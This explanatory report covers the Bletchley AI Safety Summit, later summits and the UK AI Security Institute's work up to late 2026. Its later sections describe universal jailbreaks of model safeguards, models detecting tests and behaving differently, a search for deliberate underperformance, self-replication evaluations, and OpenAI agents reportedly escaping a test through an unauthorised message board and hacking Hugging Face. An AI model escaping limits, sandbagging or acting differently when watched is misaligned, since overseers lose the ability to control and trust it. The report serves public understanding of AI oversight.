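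The Declaration's central passage names two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models.

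Getting the United States and China to sign that sentence was remarkable, but its wording is cautious. "Potential" specifies no probability or date. The terms "existential", "extinction", "superintelligence" and "AGI" do not appear in the text. The phrase "general-purpose AI models" does not mean AGI, since ChatGPT already ran on such a model. Governments could therefore sign whether they expected AGI within five years or never.

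The signatories affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They only encouraged companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and said this openness should be "context-appropriate". The governments themselves resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

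That meeting is the only item in the Declaration with a date. The Declaration imposes no legal duties, sets no capability level at which developers must stop or take precautions, and creates no body to check whether anyone has acted on it. Countries may take different approaches according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left room for both the EU's planned AI law and Sunak's refusal to write one. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the Declaration was binding, Clifford replied that it was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

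Sunak had a stronger case for the Declaration as a diplomatic first step. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it the first international statement on the nature of AI risks and said that those who had predicted China would never agree had been wrong. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disputed that it was a breakthrough, since UNESCO had already produced a global recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But a recommendation on ethics in general is a different achievement from a joint statement that the most advanced models could cause a catastrophe.

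### The agreement on testing

The first of two kinds of promise that companies made around the summit was to publish their own safety policies. On 27 October officials published a guide to emerging safety practices, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said this would let the public scrutinise the companies' positions. Participants in Donelan's roundtable discussed how such a policy should define levels of risk in advance and set out the precautions a company commits to take on reaching each level. They thought the companies were making significant progress but had to develop their policies further in "months, not years", and that such policies could not replace government standards and regulation.

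The second promise was about testing by outsiders. Clifford gave MPs the same two reasons for it that Sunak had given in October, national security and competition. To illustrate the second, he said OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious competitor at the time, but every month spent testing its next model would be a month of lost sales.

Sunak announced "a landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. Ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU joined it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, presumably treating Google and Google DeepMind as one.

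The text is weaker than Sunak's description of it. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that somebody should assess new models rigorously before and after release. Governments accepted an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". This gave the US government the leading role, because most of the companies were American. No company commits in the text to handing over a particular model, doing so a certain time before release, or holding the model back if the tests go badly.

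The closest thing to such a promise is in the Chair's Summary. Companies agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". A company could honour this by hiring a contractor of its own choice, as some already did. "Appropriate" does not specify who decides how much testing is enough, and "the next iteration" covers only one generation of models. The British government also welcomed commitments to let its new institute test models before deployment. This is firmer, but it is the government's account of what the companies had offered, and it sets no terms.

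Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had joined in good faith. He also said officials understood access to mean that they should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. They should test a chatbot through a chat window, and have the full model if the developer planned to give it away. If customers would be able to retrain the model on their own data, officials should test that too. This principle was sensible, but the text the companies had agreed did not include it.

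### Proposals put off to later summits

Participants did discuss tougher measures. The Chair's Summary describes them as "more ambitious policies" for future meetings:

- **Legal force:** governments would in due course have to put the voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing.
- **Proof of safety:** developers would have to show that a model was safe before deploying it, and governments would presume it dangerous until they did. The rule could cover existing models or only those above certain capability thresholds.
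- **Earlier testing:** governments would test models during training, including its early stages, and help develop ways to forecast what a model could do before anyone trained it.
- **Limits on failure:** governments would set standards for how often a model could fail or surprise people.
- **Testing in use:** evaluators would also examine models where people used them, and AI in critical infrastructure would need an infallible off-switch.

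They also left open how to treat open-source models, how to protect elections and how to share AI's benefits fairly. The summary does not identify who proposed what, and the only agreement it records is on the need for common international safety standards.

Requiring proof of safety would have shifted the burden of proof to the companies. Under the testing agreement, an evaluator has to find a danger and then persuade the developer to take it seriously. Under the stricter rule, a developer could not release a model it could not explain, which would have blocked every frontier model in 2023. Governments' reluctance to adopt that rule is easier to understand than their decision to put off the first measure as well, since giving the existing promises legal force would have required only what the companies had just accepted in principle.

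### Who was missing, and who set the agenda

The open letter from more than 100 organisations and individuals was as much about who had been invited as about which risks mattered. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes its examples of present harm, such as people fired by an algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by a few large companies. The signatories described a "closed door event" at which the builders of frontier AI would help shape the rules for it. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists a former chair of the government's own AI Council among the signatories.

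The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) partly supports them. It includes no trade union, although unions represent many of the people whose jobs AI may change. But it lists 46 academic and civil society organisations, compared with 40 from industry and its associates. The 46 include some of the industry's sharpest critics, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

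Emran Mian, the DSIT official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the supposed split between present and future risks was "massively oversold". Clifford pointed out that the Taskforce had opened one roundtable with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. The chairs' notes support them, as they record a whole roundtable on harm to democracy, rights and equality. Critics of the agenda could still say that no action had followed. The University of Oxford (2023) published a comment questioning the reluctance to take any step towards "hard regulation" when the risks of existing AI were known and researchers had worked out ways to address them.

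Others thought the discussion had benefited the industry. Damini Satija of Amnesty International UK said the agenda "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry". Peta Masters, a computer scientist quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, suspected leading developers of exaggerating the abilities and dangers of their products to stay "in the driver's seat". Developers did have an incentive to exaggerate, as the Government Office for Science had warned. But it was officials who wanted testers with secret intelligence involved, and a company that only wanted to advertise its models would not need to invite them. The outcome supports the critics better than the agenda does, because the companies received credit for co-operating and took on no new duties.

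The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* reproduces a joint statement by twelve organisations and individuals who had attended the summit. They wanted laws requiring independent tests at every stage of development. They argued from experience that enforceable rules dealt with harms better than voluntary measures, and that fields such as the life sciences and aerospace showed that safety regulation helps innovation. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. People who disagreed about which dangers came first could agree on compulsory testing, which would have served both sides.

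The UK government's press release on the agreement, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quoted the Australian deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Six months later, 25 leading AI scientists wrote in *Science* that governments were still doing too little to protect people from AI's risks, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

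Clifford said that, if asked in the summer, the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. They succeeded in that, but it was a modest aim given that their own guests had discussed pausing AI development to avoid the danger.

### The American announcements

The United States also made announcements on AI that week. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October, and Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, during the Bletchley roundtables. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum" of risk. She accepted that AI-enabled weapons might threaten humanity, then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

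Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), it would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as discrimination and labelling AI-generated content. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, suggested to Mian that Britain was behind, because his department could not yet say whether the British institute would do anything similar. Mian replied that Britain was moving very quickly on safety and that its regulators already had the powers they needed.

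The larger difference was in legal force. Harris said that developers would be "required to submit the results" of safety tests to the American government, whereas Britain had only asked. She called voluntary commitments an initial step and said that without strong oversight some companies would choose profit over the public's wellbeing. But the American requirement came from an executive order rather than an act of Congress, which allowed President Trump to revoke it in January 2025.

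### The report chaired by Yoshua Bengio

The summit's most durable product has been a scientific report. DSIT commissioned Bengio to chair it, and the countries at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts without large commercial interests. Sunak compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio's panel would likewise summarise existing research without doing any of its own, and make no policy recommendations. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, worried that a report 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date immediately. Clifford answered that this was why they had brought the next summit forward to six months' time.

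Bengio's team finished an interim version in May 2024, and ministers and companies used it as a starting point for talks in Seoul, as the Irish Examiner's *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI* reported. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, had 96 contributing experts. They broadly agreed that existing AI could not escape human control, but disagreed about future AI. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bell's worry was justified, because between the end of writing in December and publication in January, OpenAI announced much stronger results in mathematics, programming and reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about them. His team issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

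The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but found them improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. The change since Bletchley was greater on biological weapons. In 2023 the roundtable on misuse had spoken only of models making things "slightly easier". During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The United States had supported the first full edition but did not back the second.

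### From Seoul to New Delhi

The later summits were larger and, after Seoul, produced less on safety. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leaders gave innovation and inclusion equal priority with safety. The summit still filled one of the gaps in the Bletchley Declaration. Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. They were to publish their plans before the next summit. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

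France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. The final statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, sustainability and the public interest. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain, now under a Labour government, declined to sign the statement because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because he thought it paid too little attention to extreme risks, although campaigners had used the same phrase to criticise Bletchley for focusing on those risks too much.

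India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi after AI's "impact" and focused it on spreading AI's benefits to more people and countries. More than 80 countries, including Britain, endorsed the declaration, but its initiatives were voluntary. The table shows who signed the main text at each summit.

| Summit | Main text | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
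| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Getting the United States and China to sign together in New Delhi was easier partly because the text committed them to so little. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in November 2026, was closer to the Bletchley agenda. Six countries and ten companies promised outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The alerts went beyond anything agreed in 2023, but the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and they promised the testing only "where appropriate". The United States, Google and Meta, which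 had all joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, did not sign, and neither did China.

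## The AI Safety Institute from its founding to December 2026

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise" when AI improved quickly or unexpectedly. This mission followed from the October papers, in which officials had doubted that anyone could predict the next model. It did not depend on AGI being near, and the founding paper defined other terms but not AGI. In the UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the term.

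AISI had three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on making AI safe, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its early evaluations would cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation
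- the security of AI systems, and how easily people could get round their safeguards
- loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or help to build a more powerful successor

AISI was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not designate any system as safe. Officials explained that evaluations might miss some of what a model could do. Refusing to certify systems was sensible, because an official certificate would have given false reassurance and let developers share the blame if something went wrong. But these limits also meant that nobody in Britain had the authority to act on a bad result. Officials were still working out how companies would respond to AISI's findings.

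In June the companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models, but DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for AISI. The department kept the Taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money.

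### Whether companies gave early access

Within about four months, AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. Hogarth mentioned this in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) without naming the model, and wrote that the leading companies had shown "real engagement". Politico had reported in April 2024 that most leading laboratories, except Google DeepMind, had not yet let AISI test their new models before release.

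Access improved later that year. Britain and the United States had agreed in April to make their testing compatible. Their institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both governments published the results and named the models, so these tests are the best public evidence that companies were keeping their word. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 systems, though only some before release.

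The arrangement broke down in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted users because it has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released, so AISI had good reason to test it. METR (2026), the American non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, did get access for ten working days.

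The cause became clearer on 25 September, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Three days earlier, the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

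The US government then backed down, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could share models with Britain again (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access and conclude that AISI can no longer take access for granted.

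Companies mostly kept their promise after a slow start, although they had promised very little. Clifford had warned MPs in 2023 that the companies could withdraw at any time, but when the interruption came, the American government had asked for it. The testing agreement at Bletchley had made each government responsible for models developed in its own country, so Britain had little basis for objecting when the American government wanted to go first.

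### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its main results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. One experiment tested whether AI models help an attacker more than a web search does, a question DSIT had left open in October 2023.

The researchers asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the procedure for producing live virus from genetic material. One group could use frontier models, and the comparison group had only the internet. AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and could not work. Scientists also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring.

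The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would succeed with AI, or between 41 and 66 across the confidence interval. This is a large effect, and it settles the narrow question of whether models add anything to a web search. Writing down a procedure is still much easier than carrying it out. AISI found in other studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more did better, but it gave no figures.

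AISI's testers also try to break the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. They had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they had tested, but the work was getting harder. An expert needed ten minutes to get forbidden answers about biology from one model, and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later. AISI found that safeguards had improved much less outside biology and at some companies.

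The founding paper had also listed deception as a concern. AISI's researchers searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, and found none. In a few cases, a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. The researchers acknowledged that their method could miss a model that hid its intentions well.

AISI had two limitations as a public watchdog. It did not name the models or companies in the report, so readers can't tell whose safeguards failed in ten minutes. It also often could not retrain the models it tested, so it may have underestimated them. Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that officials should test retraining wherever customers could do it.

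### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the Labour government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to dropping bias from its remit. In response to doubts about the change, Kyle said AISI's work would stay the same.

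He was right about most of it, as the AI Security Institute still lists research on cyber misuse, safeguards, loss of control and AI's influence on people. In one survey for the Trends Report, a third of 2,028 British participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. But the current list of research areas omits bias, discrimination and privacy, which were all in the founding paper. The omission gave a clear example to critics who had said in 2023 that the government cared too little about present harms.

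The new name does not describe the institute's work very well. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI of any kind. By those definitions, research on loss of control is safety work. The renaming came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and it probably made AISI easier to defend in Washington.

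### Money, staff and the missing law

In late 2026 AISI had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. The government had therefore kept its promise of long-term funding through a change of party and two changes of prime minister. Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was its director, and Hogarth remained its chair. AISI still described itself as part of DSIT, although ministers had since created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

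AISI still had no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Labour had won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim but did not name a bill, and ministers then kept postponing one. Two years later, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks to cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

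The delay became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but existing law gave him no power to enforce this.

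Ministers turned to a bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They said they would consider using it to cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Days later they proposed a new clause that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

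Such a power would fill the largest gap in the arrangements of 2023, but it might not have solved the problem of September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British legal demand that conflicted with a White House request, and Britain has less influence over them than the White House does. The power would work better against a company that simply preferred not to co-operate.

Parliament had not yet settled the matter in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British regulation. These included the absence of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. Participants in the Bletchley summit had discussed similar measures three years earlier and left them for future meetings.

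### The forecasts of 2023 against later results

AISI began testing in November 2023, so officials who wrote forecasts that October had no series of measurements to extrapolate from. The Trends Report provides such a series.

| What AISI measured | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
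| Length of cyber task that models can complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

Officials thought it unlikely, meaning a chance of roughly one in three, that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, and it did not. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level cyber task, the kind that normally requires ten years' experience. But models still did badly at carrying out a nine-stage attack on a simulated network. They were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two.

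The forecast was narrowly right about the date. The Hugging Face attack, which apparently no one ordered, came seven months after the end of 2025. Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Most of those attacks presumably still had a person behind them. Anyone could see in 2023, as Hogarth did, that models that wrote better code would help hackers. How fast they were improving became clear only when AISI measured the length of cyber tasks they could complete and found it doubling about every eight months.

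Officials were also right that open models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. The Trends Report put them four to eight months behind, depending on the test. In a newer comparison of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap on the same measure had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

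The size of the gap between closed and open models matters more than who is ahead. Anyone can download an open model and cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. If the gap stays at its recent size, governments will have about six months between the first closed model with a dangerous hacking ability and an open model that offers it to everyone. Officials knew in 2023 that open models were hard to control, but had no estimate of the delay.

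DSIT's remark that **AI agents** often got stuck in loops was accurate at the time but out of date within two years. The change came partly from better models and partly from better scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps. Scaffolds made the most difference in late 2024, when they added almost 40 per cent to the success rate on a standard set of programming problems. The direction of progress was foreseeable, since DSIT had named the use of tools as a likely source of it, but the timing was not. In May 2024 Hogarth thought capable agents were only a possibility for the next generation of models, and was unsure what they would be able to do by the end of 2025.

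The experts consulted in 2023 expected AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. AISI wrote in 2025 that it was "plausible" that progress would lead to AGI "in the coming years". The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg.

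If Hassabis is right, the people at frontier laboratories who told the Government Office for Science to expect AGI between 2028 and 2033 were close, and the surveys that put a 50% chance of AGI between 2040 and 2068 were at least a decade too late. But he and Legg both work for a developer, and the Office's warning about commercial interests still applies. Legg has also been predicting human-level AI by about 2028 for well over a decade, so his estimate is less of a reaction to recent progress than it seems. Anthropic's evidence in September was more mixed. The company judged Mythos 5.1 to be much less able than its own researchers, and METR's findings were consistent with that.

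AISI has since become more worried. The founding paper had mentioned the possibility of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement as something evaluators might track. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that this possibility had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the passage that Burnham read to MPs, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.
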